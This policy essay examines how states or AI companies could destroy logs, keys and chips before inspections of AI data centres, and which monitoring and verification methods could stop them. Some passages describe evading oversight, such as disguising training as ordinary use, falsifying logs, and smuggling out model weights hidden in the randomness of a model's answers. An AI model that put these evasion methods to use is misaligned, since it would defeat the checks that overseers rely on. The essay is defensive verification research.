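Computers can finish these jobs quickly, and the decision to start them can be quick too. In November 2014 French inspectors arrived unannounced at Uber's Paris office. "Please kill access now," an Uber lawyer emailed colleagues, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which examined a large leak of the company's records. The lawyer sent the email at 3.14 pm, apparently after the raid had begun, and a technician in Denmark reported 13 minutes later that it was done, according to a Guardian report quoted by VPNOverview.

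The command disconnected the office's computers from Uber's servers, so the inspectors could not reach documents stored there. ICIJ found that Uber used this "kill switch" over nearly a year during raids in France, Romania, the Netherlands, Belgium, India and Hungary. When about 25 police officers raided the Paris office again in March 2015, an Uber lobbyist told a colleague that staff had lost access immediately and that the police "won't be able to get much if anything". In Belgium that month, officials gave local staff no chance to contact Uber's executives. VPNOverview reports that Uber prepared better for raids afterwards.

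Investigators were inside two Uber offices in Montreal at 10.40 one morning when the company's laptops, phones and tablets all restarted at once. They suspected that someone was tampering with the data remotely, so they switched the devices off. They seized 14 computers and 74 phones. Uber's general manager in Quebec told them that engineers in San Francisco had encrypted everything, according to court records described in WebJosh's *Uber deliberately dodged authorities, ignored rules in early years, leaked documents show*. A Canadian judge found that Uber's conduct had "all the characteristics of an attempt to obstruct justice" (Business Insider's translation).

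Uber confirmed in January 2018 that it used to have a tool that could lock computers and phones and change passwords from its San Francisco headquarters, according to *Uber used tech tool to shield data from police outside US* (2018). A spokeswoman for Travis Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive, later told ICIJ that such measures protected intellectual property and the privacy of riders and drivers. She said that Uber's lawyers had approved them and that they did not delete anything.

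In at least one case, Uber later handed over records that the authorities had initially been unable to reach, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. Uber had locked the evidence without erasing it. But engineers who can encrypt a laptop from another country could usually destroy the key as well, and investigators in the room would see the same thing on the screen. Whether the key still exists matters when a court can order the company to unlock the data, but an international inspectorate might have to ask the government it was inspecting to get the data unlocked.

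The investigators in Montreal reacted sensibly, because laptop disks keep their contents without power. Switching off an AI data centre would wipe the chips' memory, and inspectors would need the keys to read the encrypted disks once power returned. They would therefore have to decide before they arrived which evidence they most wanted to save. Guarding the doors would not help much if staff elsewhere could still send commands to the site.

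The European Commission was more successful in recovering data from a phone at International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), an American supplier of perfume ingredients. From 7 to 10 March 2023, its inspectors searched the company's French premises for evidence of illegal agreements with competitors. A senior employee who had learned that he was a target deleted WhatsApp messages he had exchanged with a competitor, and IFF then submitted his phone without mentioning the deletion. The inspectors noticed it when they examined the phone. According to the Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 24 June 2024* (2024), they restored most and possibly all of the relevant messages, with IFF's help.

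The Commission thought a fine of 0.30 per cent of turnover was appropriate but halved it because IFF had admitted the deletion at once and cooperated. That left 0.15 per cent of IFF's €10.6 billion turnover, or €15.9 million. The legal maximum was 1 per cent, about €106 million. The Commission added nothing for the duration of the offence, because deleting the messages had taken only an instant. The offence was producing incomplete records, so the Commission could punish it without first proving that IFF had broken competition law.

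The inspectors recovered the messages because they had the phone, the company cooperated, and the employee had evidently not erased them thoroughly. If he had destroyed the only key to an encrypted phone, they might have recovered nothing from it, but the competitor could still have had a copy of the conversation.

### Copies, keys and gaps

Copies held by other people are also the main obstacle to quick erasure at an AI company. Developers keep backups, often in another building, because a fire or a mistyped command could otherwise destroy months of work. If they rent storage from a cloud company, they usually cannot reach the physical disks. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that cryptographic erasure may then be the only practical way to purge the data. It would not erase the cloud company's records, such as bills, which may show how many chips the developer rented and for how long. A network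 company may also know how much data left the site, and the electricity supplier has meter readings.

These outside records helped in Iraq because many of the suppliers and banks were abroad. A government that controls the cloud company, the network company and the power station could order all of them to erase their files. Privately held copies therefore protect better against a dishonest company than against a dishonest state, unless some are held in another country.

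Cryptographic erasure can also fail. It works only if the company encrypted the data before storing it and then destroys every copy of the key. A company that switched on encryption halfway through a project may have left readable data on its disks. Companies also keep spare keys, because losing the only key would mean losing the model, and these spares make a hurried clean-up less certain to succeed. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on cryptographic erasure when backups of the keys exist, unless the organisation knows exactly how and where it kept them.

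Inspectors could also remove the scrambled disks and keep them in case they became readable later. Connolly notes that the final text of the standard includes a warning that quantum computers or other advances could eventually make cryptographic erasure inadequate for data that stays sensitive for a long time. Data recovered that way might have historical value, but it would come too late for an inspector who needed an answer that week.

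Evidence held by staff is harder to erase. Engineers may have code, messages and charts of a training run's progress on their laptops and phones. A chart could show when a run took place and roughly how long it lasted. To remove all of these files, managers would have to give orders to many people, any of whom might refuse, forget an old laptop or tell somebody. For this reason, Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes and staff interviews alongside technical monitoring. They think it is unclear how well these measures would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are, and how well they can lie.

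Even a perfect deletion can leave a gap. If one week of scheduler logs were missing for those 10,000 chips, 1.68 million chip-hours would be unaccounted for. Inspectors who had counted the chips and seen the electricity bill would know that the chips had been in use, but not for what. A tamper-evident log, a record built to reveal later deletions, would at least show that somebody had removed the entries.

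A gap in the logs would count against an honest company too, just as missing paperwork counted against Iraq. But logs go missing for ordinary reasons. Disks fail, storage costs money, and many systems automatically delete old entries.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was routinely deleting chat logs when a court told it to stop. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and it and other news publishers wanted the logs for their copyright case. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later, she refused to reconsider the order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

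OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order was "sweeping, unprecedented" and threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. The objection had some merit, because the order covered everybody's chats to preserve those of the few who might have been copying newspaper articles. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they might have been infringing copyright.

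On 9 October Wang ended OpenAI's general duty to keep new logs. The company still had to preserve the logs it had already saved and data from flagged accounts, according to Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

The order applied only from the day it was issued, at least 16 months after the newspaper had sued. It could not bring back chats that OpenAI had already deleted. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem if it had to wait until it was suspicious before it could demand that a company keep its logs.

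The privacy objection would be weaker for most evidence of a training run. A scheduler log lists jobs and chips and contains no conversations. A company would have a better commercial case for secrecy, because the log could show a competitor how the company divides its computing between projects.

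## How quickly AI chips could be moved, and what would remain

AI chips take longer to remove than files because they come in steel cabinets that weigh about as much as a car. Nobody has publicly timed how long it takes to clear an AI data centre before an inspection, so the estimates below combine manufacturers' specifications with assumed working speeds. The best check on them is a hurried removal of Twitter's servers in 2022.

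### A rack of 72 chips

Operators of large AI data centres now often buy chips by the rack, a cabinet that arrives already wired. The chip designer NVIDIA puts 72 AI chips in each rack of its newest large system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as it did in the previous generation. HPE, an American server maker, sells the earlier version with 18 trays of four AI chips each and nine trays of switches that connect the chips. That rack is 2.5 metres tall, 60 centimetres wide and about a metre deep, and it draws 132 kilowatts.

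HPE gives the rack's loaded weight as 3,300 pounds, or 1.5 tonnes. TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like* gives 1.36 tonnes for a slightly older model, so 1.4 tonnes is a fair round figure. The cabling that links the chips need not prevent the rack from being moved, because it is inside the rack and can travel with it. PC Gamer's *Imagine how big Nvidia's GB200 AI superchip is in person* puts the number of cables in that bundle at 5,000.

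To take a rack out of service, staff would stop its jobs, shut down its computers, and unplug up to eight power feeds and then the network cables that run to other racks. Liquid coolant carries away about 90 per cent of the heat, so they would also have to close valves, detach hoses and probably drain the rack. Lenovo, which makes a version of the same rack, tells customers to have two 30-litre coolant tanks, a pump, an air compressor and a spill kit ready whenever a technician services one. Finally, staff would release any earthquake anchors and roll the rack to a truck. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* advises owners to contact the company for help with moving a system, but a government hiding its chips would presumably not do so.

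The crew could also leave the cabinet behind and take only the trays that hold the chips. Lenovo's tray weighs 29 kilograms and measures about 77 by 44 by 4 centimetres, so it would fit in the boot of a car. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors at the gate may not search private cars. Moving one four-chip tray per trip would empty a data centre slowly, but about eight vans could carry the trays for a thousand chips, which weigh about 7 tonnes in total.

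### Overnight or a month

A thousand chips fill 14 racks, which together weigh about 20 tonnes and would fit on one large truck. Two teams working a ten-hour night would have about 85 minutes for each rack. That seems plausible for people who have practised, so even 24 hours' notice could be too long.

A hundred thousand chips fill about 1,390 racks, which weigh more than 1,900 tonnes and make about 100 truckloads. The removal time is:

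days = number of chips ÷ (chips per rack × racks removed per day).

If crews remove 50 racks a day and each rack holds 72 chips, removing 100,000 chips would take 100,000 ÷ (72 × 50), or about 28 days. The rate of 50 racks a day is an assumption, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

In December 2022 Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, wanted to move its servers from a rented data centre in Sacramento to Portland. Managers told him it would take six to nine months. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Moving?*, which draws on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, a cheap removal firm then moved about 700 racks, each weighing 1.13 tonnes, in three days.

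Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day* quotes the biography. An employee had said that one set of contractors would need to lift the floor panels with suction cups, and another would need to disconnect the power cables and earthquake rods underneath. Musk borrowed a pocket knife, opened the floor and pulled out the plugs himself. The movers rolled the racks out without crates and tied them down with straps from a shop.

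The managers had good reasons for their estimate. It allowed for keeping Twitter running and upgrading the rooms in Portland, and the service was unstable for two months after the move. But a state that only wants to get racks out of a building can ignore most of this, so inspectors should be wary of a company's estimate of how long a move would take. Still, 233 racks a day is probably too fast for AI chips, because Twitter's racks were lighter than AI racks and almost certainly had no liquid cooling to drain.

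Installation times suggest slower rates. Musk's AI company xAI says it built its first large data centre, Colossus, in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92 (xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*). Adding 100,000 chips in 92 days is equivalent to installing about 15 racks a day, at 72 chips per rack, although the 92 days may have included work on the power supply and cooling. Lockwood cites NVIDIA as saying training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. If all of the first 100,000 chips were in place by then, which is far from certain, the rate was the equivalent of about 73 racks a day.

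| Racks a day | Basis | Time to remove 100,000 chips | Gone after 24 hours | After 5 days | After 24 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | xAI's second stage, 92 days | 92 days | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 50 | Assumption | 28 days | 4% | 18% | 86% |
| 73 | xAI's first racks, 19 days | 19 days | 5% | 26% | All |
| 233 | Twitter's move | 6 days | 17% | 84% | All |

The last three columns use the notice period in the IAEA's Additional Protocol, the longest wait under the Chemical Weapons Convention with minimum notice, and the limit in the 2015 Iran deal. At a site this large, most of the chips would still be there after 24 hours at any of these speeds, although 3,600 could be removed in that time at the assumed rate. After the 24 days in the Iran deal, few would remain unless removal was as slow as xAI's second stage.

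The owner would also need somewhere to store the racks, but a modest warehouse would do, since they would cover about 900 square metres packed side by side. PC Gamer quotes a figure of around $3 million per rack, which would make the whole set worth more than $4 billion. Few governments would leave that much equipment idle for long, and to use it again, the owner would need another building with about 183 megawatts of power for the racks alone.

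Moving the chips makes sense mainly if having them is itself a violation, for example because the state never declared them. If the suspected violation is a forbidden training run on declared chips, the company can erase its files and leave the chips in place.

### What an emptied building would show

After the racks were gone, inspectors would still find the equipment that had powered and cooled them. HPE recommends that a data centre have capacity for peaks of 192 kilowatts per rack and at least one cooling unit for every eight racks. A hall for 100,000 chips would need at least 174 cooling units, with pipes leading to large outdoor heat exchangers, and an electrical substation. Even if workers removed the cooling units, inspectors could count the pipe connections and power feeds to estimate how many racks the hall could have held.

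The floor is another clue. Introl's *GB200 NVL72 Deployment*, a blog post by an installer of these systems, puts the load under a rack at 1,875 kilograms per square metre and says standard raised floors, rated for 1,000, need steel plates. Overhead cable routes may also remain. NVIDIA's *White Space Infrastructure*, a design guide, recommends keeping cable runs in one common type of network to 50 metres or less, so the layout can suggest which racks worked together. Thick bundles of fibre leaving the building would show that it could exchange a lot of data with other sites.

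NVIDIA plans for about 40,000 of its newest chips in a 100-megawatt site, or 2.5 kilowatts a chip in total. An empty building with a 250-megawatt supply could therefore have held about 100,000 of them. This is only an estimate of capacity, because the owner may have filled only half the hall, or used older chips that do less work with the same power.

A data center's capacity also remains after its tenant leaves. The Real Deal's *Elon Musk Does a U-Turn on Sacramento Data Centers* (2023) reports that Tesla leased the space Twitter had left, plus additional space, for machine learning. A state could similarly remove forbidden chips and have permitted ones running in the same hall when inspectors arrived. The heavy power feeds might look suspicious, since ordinary servers need far less power, but the government could say the hall was for weather forecasting or physics, and this might be true.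 HPE, for example, sells a rack with up to 136 AI chips for both scientific simulation and AI.

Outside records could narrow down what the site held and when it shut down. An electricity company's bills show how much energy the site used each month, and a sudden drop gives a rough date for the shutdown. Suppliers' invoices and shipping papers can show how many racks the owner bought and when they arrived. Lenovo requires a rack's serial number before providing support, so a maker's repair files may link a particular rack to an address. A landlord may have entry records. At Sacramento, visitors needed a retinal scan to enter each company's room, and two of the movers had trouble signing in because they had no identification.

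Records held abroad would again be the hardest for a state to alter, but a foreign supplier knows only where it sent a rack and may never learn that the rack was later moved.

Suppose an agreement limited any single training run to 50 million chip-hours, and 100,000 chips ran for 100 days, a total of 240 million chip-hours. The electricity bill would be consistent with one run at nearly five times the limit, with six legal runs of 40 million each, or with no training at all, if the chips had been answering users' questions. Inspectors could not tell from the building which of these happened, or which model the company trained. The building would be much better evidence against a state that had promised to have no undeclared data centres, because the state would have to explain a 250-megawatt supply to an undeclared hall whatever the chips were doing.

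### Why there is no equivalent of a uranium particle

Enrichment leaves a record in the isotopes of stray uranium particles, but computation has no such by-product. A chip works by switching tiny electric charges on and off, and the next job overwrites the results of the last one. Only heat escapes, and a kilowatt of heat is the same whether it comes from a forbidden training run or a weather forecast.

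Training a dangerous model also involves much the same operations as training a harmless one, mostly multiplying and adding huge tables of numbers. A chip that its owner has wiped and returned to ordinary work carries no known lasting mark of the earlier job.

However, a rack contains more than AI chips. NVIDIA (2025) describes trays with about 15 terabytes of local disk space each, or 276 terabytes per rack. Software can use this space to keep copies of training data and temporary checkpoints. Each tray also has a small management computer, and NVIDIA's manual includes instructions for handling that computer's event log and restoring its factory settings. The log is more likely to contain faults and restarts than details of the training, but these entries could still help show when the rack was used.

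People in a hurry may forget these disks. The movers had already unplugged Twitter's servers and rolled them out when Musk's cousin, who was directing the move, learned that the company was supposed to wipe the user data on them. The wiping software wasn't working, so the team bought padlocks for the trucks. If inspectors had stopped one of those trucks, they would have found the data on it. A better-prepared owner of HPE's racks could avoid this with cryptographic erasure, because the racks use self-encrypting disks.

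Wear is another possible exception. Heat and voltage gradually change how fast transistors switch, and some memory cells that hold the same value for a very long time can become slightly biased towards it. Tests for ageing might show that a supposedly new chip had been used heavily for a year. Identifying a particular training run would be much harder, because training keeps changing the stored values and later jobs add more wear, so an agreement should not rely on inspectors being able to do it.

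Engineers could instead design chips to keep a record. Baker and colleagues examine one option, security features that make a chip log traces of its activity for confidential analysis. They warn of unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side does not trust. Insecure chips already in use might also need replacing.

Finding AI chips after they had been moved would prove less than finding Iraq's calutrons did in 1991. The calutrons were evidence of a secret enrichment programme wherever they were found, whereas a rack of AI chips on a truck might be an ordinary delivery to a bank. The rack's serial number could show that it had come from the suspected site, but not what it had been used for there.

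### Watching from outside

Large AI sites are hard to hide while they are operating. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes dated estimates of the computing power at the biggest ones. It estimates that Colossus reached the equivalent of 100,000 chips of one standard type on 2 September 2024 and 200,000 on 17 February 2025. Amateurs also watch these sites. On 28 May 2026 an aerial observer counted 18 newly delivered battery units beside Tesla's AI cluster in Texas, eight of them already on their supports, according to *Giga Texas Cortex 2 Megapack Expansion Accelerates* (2026), a blog post by Basenor, a car accessories seller.

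Batteries, transformers and cooling equipment stand outdoors, where they can be counted in photographs, but chips enter and leave through a covered loading bay. Emptying a site with 100,000 chips at 50 racks a day would take about four truckloads a day, which could easily pass for normal deliveries. Satellites might be more likely to detect a faster removal, but they pass over at intervals, and crews could load at night. Baker and colleagues class satellite images among the "less robust" supplements to other methods.

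A thermal camera might be more useful for dating a shutdown. The racks at such a site give off 183 megawatts of heat, and the outdoor cooling equipment would cool down after they were switched off. But the camera couldn't show whether the racks were still in the hall or in a warehouse 200 kilometres away. The owner could also replace the missing racks with electric heaters, which would keep up both the heat and the electricity bill.

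People at the site may notice more. In Sacramento, other workers at the data centre watched Musk's team with amazement and horror. The landlord's senior executives heard about the move when only four racks were on the truck and ordered the team to stop, but it carried on. In a government building where every guard works for the same ministry, fewer people would be likely to object or tell an outsider.

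### A small cluster in an ordinary building

None of this helps much with a thousand chips. They fill 14 racks, which need less than 2 megawatts and two cooling units and take up about 9 square metres of floor, plus room to walk around them. With HPE's denser racks, eight would be enough. A factory or a university could house them without any change that stood out in satellite images.

Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's engineering SuperLab* describes one of four nondescript sites near NVIDIA's headquarters where the company tests new hardware. All four had appeared within two years, and NVIDIA had not previously disclosed their locations. The company faced no inspections and presumably just wanted to keep unreleased products private, but its experience shows how little attention such sites attract.

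Even a much larger site can start in an existing building. xAI set up Colossus in a disused industrial building, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. Colossus's power demand soon revealed its size, but power demand would not have exposed a cluster a hundredth as large.

A thousand chips are too few for most of the training that current proposals aim to control. That could change as chips improve. NVIDIA projects that training some large models takes a quarter as many of its newest chips as of the previous generation. Scher and Thiergart also warn that several groups of about 5,000 chips could share a large training run over a network.

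Splitting up a cluster makes it quicker to hide as well. If a state spread 100,000 chips over 20 buildings, each building would hold 70 racks and draw about 9 megawatts. Twenty crews, each removing 50 racks a day, could empty all the buildings in a day and a half, whereas one crew at a single site would need 28 days. The state would have to find enough people and trucks to move 1,000 racks a day, and keep everyone involved quiet.

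Olli Heinonen worried about small workshops in Iran for similar reasons, and a small AI cluster is even harder to detect because its work leaves no dust. Inspectors who arrived late might find a few pipe fittings and a heavy-duty power feed in a room now full of office furniture. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centres. Tracking is easier because only a few companies make advanced AI chips, but inspectors would still have to trace the chips already sold and stop smugglers from diverting new ones.

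## What access and records AI inspectors would need

How long AI inspectors can afford to wait depends on what they are looking for. The times below are estimates.

| Evidence | Removal time | What survives | Longest access delay at which inspection would still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a chip's working memory | Seconds, by cutting the power | Nothing, unless somebody saved a snapshot | None |
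| Encrypted weights and checkpoints | A fraction of a second, by destroying the key | Scrambled data, spare keys, copies elsewhere | None |
| Scheduler, network and power logs | Under a minute | A gap, plus bills and meter readings that other companies hold | None |
| Files on company laptops and phones | Minutes | Private copies, other people's copies, what staff remember | Minutes for the files, months for interviews |
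| 1,000 chips | One night | Power feeds, pipe fittings, invoices | A few hours |
| 100,000 chips | About four weeks | Substation, cooling equipment, invoices | One day with 4% gone, five days with 18% gone |
| Power supply and cooling of a large site | Probably months | Foundations, old satellite pictures | Several weeks |
| Records held abroad | Beyond the operator's reach | The records themselves | As long as the holder keeps them |

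A 24-hour deadline like the one in the IAEA's Additional Protocol would protect most of the chips at a large site from removal. At a small site, inspectors would also need to monitor the exits. But no deadline can protect weights and logs. Even if a government agreed to grant access within ten minutes of a request, the operator could erase every log and destroy every encryption key before the inspectors entered. Inspectors therefore have to secure this evidence routinely, before anyone has made an accusation.

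### Inspectors, seals and meters

Inspectors already on site do not have to wait for access. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven, challenge inspections in six and tamper-proof cameras in five. Resident inspectors could count the chips, check the cameras and stop anyone from removing a rack. They would find it much harder to notice a deletion, because an engineer can run the command from another country and the racks look the same afterwards.

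Inspectors could see more if the operator let them read the code on the chips. That would expose some of the operator's most valuable secrets, so Scher and Thiergart suggest using a neutral party, such as inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home countries. Even then, inspectors could not easily confirm that the code they were shown was the code on the chips.

Video is less intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote walkthroughs, in which an auditor directs a live video tour of a data centre to check that restricted chips are where they should be. A tour could start long before inspectors could fly in, but it wouldn't show whether a disk had been erased, because erased disks look the same as any others.

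Another option is to freeze the site when inspectors ask to enter. Resident inspectors could seal the storage rooms and cabinets within minutes. If the operator's staff applied the seals instead, the freeze would depend on their honesty, as it did at Iraq's sensitive sites. Inspectors would watch the doors, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for vehicles leaving a site. But seals only stop people from touching the disks. To block commands from outside, inspectors would also have to cut the network cables, which would disconnect the operator's customers. Even then, somebody could have destroyed the encryption keys beforehand.

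An operator could not delete power and network readings while inspectors wait if each reading went to a third party as soon as the meter took it. It is harder to tell from the readings what the chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The software used measurements such as power draw and network traffic from cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to fool it. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise training as ordinary use of a model by accepting a slowdown of perhaps 20 per cent.

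They also propose limiting the network rather than only metering it. Technicians would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could handle text replies to users but not a large training run. Inspectors could check the cabling with visits and cameras, without reading any code, and Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready in less than a year. The limit has the advantage of making the violation harder to commit, which leaves less evidence to preserve. But it would hamper services that handle images or video, and it may not work for long. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections.

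### How a tamper-evident log works

An operator could also send copies of its records to an outside party. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive detailed, anonymised reports on how the chips are used. This could work for scheduler logs, which are fairly small, but no developer would hand its weights, its most valuable files, to an inspectorate that might include its rivals' governments.

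The operator can keep the files and give inspectors only a hash of each one, which is a short code calculated from the file. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation and get the same code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry's fingerprint is calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips records its daily use in thousands of chip-hours. To keep the arithmetic simple, each fingerprint here has only two digits. The computer multiplies the previous day's fingerprint by 7, adds the day's figure and keeps the last two digits.

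| Day | Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if somebody deletes Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 240 | 7 × 0 + 240 = 240 | 40 | 40 |
| Tuesday | 185 | 7 × 40 + 185 = 465 | 65 | No entry |
| Wednesday | 230 | 7 × 65 + 230 = 685 | 85 | 7 × 40 + 230 = 510, so 10 |
| Thursday | 120 | 7 × 85 + 120 = 715 | 15 | 7 × 10 + 120 = 190, so 90 |

On Thursday evening the operator sends the inspectorate the log's latest fingerprint, the number 15. On Friday somebody deletes Tuesday's entry and recalculates the later fingerprints. The shortened log is internally consistent, but it ends in 90 instead of 15, so the inspectorate knows that somebody has changed it. If the operator had sent a fingerprint every evening, the inspectorate could also tell that the changes began with Tuesday's entry. If the operator had sent none, it could have presented 90 as the correct number and nobody could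 have contradicted it.

This two-digit version is easy to cheat, because changing Tuesday's 185 to 85 leaves the fingerprint at 65. Real fingerprints are often 256 bits long, which allows more than 10^77 possible values, and there is no known practical way to find a second log with the same fingerprint.

The chain does not detect false entries. If the operator did a forbidden training run on Tuesday and logged it as weather forecasting, the fingerprint would match the false entry and every later check would pass. A matching fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the log since the operator sent the fingerprint. It also cannot restore a deleted entry. But the operator has to write the false entry by Tuesday evening, before it knows what inspectors will learn from the power meter, a supplier's invoice or a former employee.

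### Fingerprints of the weights

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed using fingerprints to enforce rules on AI training. The design adapts an earlier technique that lets a developer prove it trained a model, and much of the later work builds on Shavit's design.

A chip's built-in control software would pause the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. The software would then calculate a fingerprint of that copy. The chip would either keep the fingerprint in memory that the owner cannot alter, or send it to a server the inspectorate trusts and wait for confirmation before resuming. The timing has to be random because the owner could otherwise swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

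Later, inspectors would pick some chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. The owner would have to produce the weights matching each fingerprint, along with the data, settings and checkpoints that led to them. A computer cluster that both sides trusted would repeat selected stretches of the training to check the owner's account.

This makes erasing files much less useful to an owner. If the owner destroys the weights, the fingerprint remains, and the owner can no longer explain it. Iraq had the same problem after it secretly destroyed its missiles, but an AI owner would know the rule in advance.

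Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to check to catch a training run about 17 times larger than the one that produced the language model Chinchilla. If an owner has 100,000 chips, and each saves a fingerprint about once every ten days, 771 chip inspections a year give a 90 per cent chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end. Shavit estimated that covering 10 million faster chips worldwide would take about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. By comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a later count of 20.2 million chips, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

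Several parts of the design do not exist yet. Many chips already in use lack the security features it needs. The control software cannot reliably distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Repeating a training run never gives exactly the same weights, because of small variations in the hardware. Inspectors would therefore have to accept small differences, which a clever owner might exploit to pass off a false account of the training. Shavit left reliable detection of such fakes to later research.

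### What is ready

Three surveys broadly agree on what inspectors could use soon. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that, with political will, governments could set up physical inspections and registers of chip use within a year, and jointly monitored entrances within two. They estimated that it would take one to five years before inspectors could repeat parts of a training run on a trusted cluster. Baker and colleagues considered whistleblower programmes and interviews the most readily available methods, and expected that states could get around technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress.

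In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 methods and reached much the same conclusion. Ansari found that the methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. Physical inspection and rough power monitoring were ready, but methods for proving how a developer had trained a model still needed research. Counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread.

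A newer design would record data at the edge of the data centre, so inspectors would not have to wait for new chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would fingerprint all data entering or leaving the site and send the fingerprints to the inspectorate. The operator would keep the data and have to produce it for checking in a secure facility when the inspectorate asks. Each side could monitor the device with optical splitters, simple pieces of glass that copy a light signal, so neither would have to trust a processor the other built. The operator could see that only fingerprints reach the inspectorate.

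The device is supposed to stop the operator from getting the results of a secret training run out unrecorded, though it would not stop the run itself. Even that is hard, because the small random variations in a model's answers could carry a hidden message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips could in the worst case smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. They suggest making the answers exactly repeatable, which would remove most of the room for hidden messages. The design also assumes that no other cable or radio link leaves the building, so somebody would still have to inspect the walls. Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months.

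If governments signed an agreement now, they would have to start with inspectors, cameras, power meters and daily cryptographic hashes of ordinary logs. None of these needs a new kind of chip. Together they would make it difficult to remove chips or rewrite records later, but an operator could still falsify its logs from the start.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors do not have to check every record. If a fraction *p* of the records is false or altered and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one bad record is:

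1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 1 per cent of chips have altered records, each check has a 99 per cent chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so inspectors would find at least one altered record about 95 per cent of the time. This is true whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if only one record in a thousand is bad, inspectors would need 3,200 checks to find one with 96 per cent confidence.

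The calculation assumes that checking a bad record always exposes it. If a check does so only half the time, 300 checks have about a 78 per cent chance of exposing at least one bad record. The inspectorate also has to choose the sample itself, after receiving the fingerprints, or the operator could falsify only the records it knew nobody would check.

Random checks are good at finding large violations but not tiny ones, so they suit an agreement on large training runs. They would be little help against somebody who had run a small but dangerous model for an afternoon.

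### Secrets, spying and cost

Companies would worry most about their trade secrets. Fingerprints protect these fairly well, but inspectors must eventually check some real files. Baker and colleagues propose doing this in a trusted cluster. The inspectorate would supply and guard the computers, while the operator would control what information left the room. In the strictest version, only a yes or a no would leave. This is a good solution in principle, but governments have not yet built such clusters for rival states to use.

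Military work is harder to accommodate, because a government may refuse to reveal even what kind of job its chips are doing. It could exempt some chips, as long as there were too few to break the agreement. For example, an agreement might limit any training run to 50 million chip-hours, and a site might have 100,000 chips. Exempting 5 per cent of them would free only 12 million chip-hours in 100 days, but exempting a quarter would free 60 million, enough for a forbidden run. The agreement would therefore need to cap the number of exempt chips, and inspectors would need to count them. Iraq's presidential sites had no comparable limit on what they could hold.

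After the spying inside UNSCOM, governments would also distrust the inspectors and their equipment. A power meter could contain a hidden microphone or a way to shut down the site. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use devices with the same simple, published design, scan them, take some apart at random and restrict what they can transmit. Officials of the host state could accompany inspectors everywhere, as they have done for decades in nuclear arms control.

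The locations of data centres would be useful to an enemy air force. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But those two countries could deter each other from attacking, and a weaker state that had watched the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites might not be reassured by their example.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least to the simpler measures. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the text users exchange with a model costs about 0.01 per cent as much as processing it. Twenty resident inspectors at $300,000 each a year would cost $6 million annually, or 0.15 per cent of the roughly $4 billion cost of 100,000 chips in racks. Replacing chips would be far more expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million new ones at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Pausing chips to record their memory also costs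 money, and Shavit thought developers would accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than a 20 per cent one.

### Sites with no equipment installed

None of these measures works at a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Such a site has no meter, camera or fingerprints, and its operator can erase all the evidence as soon as inspectors ask to visit.

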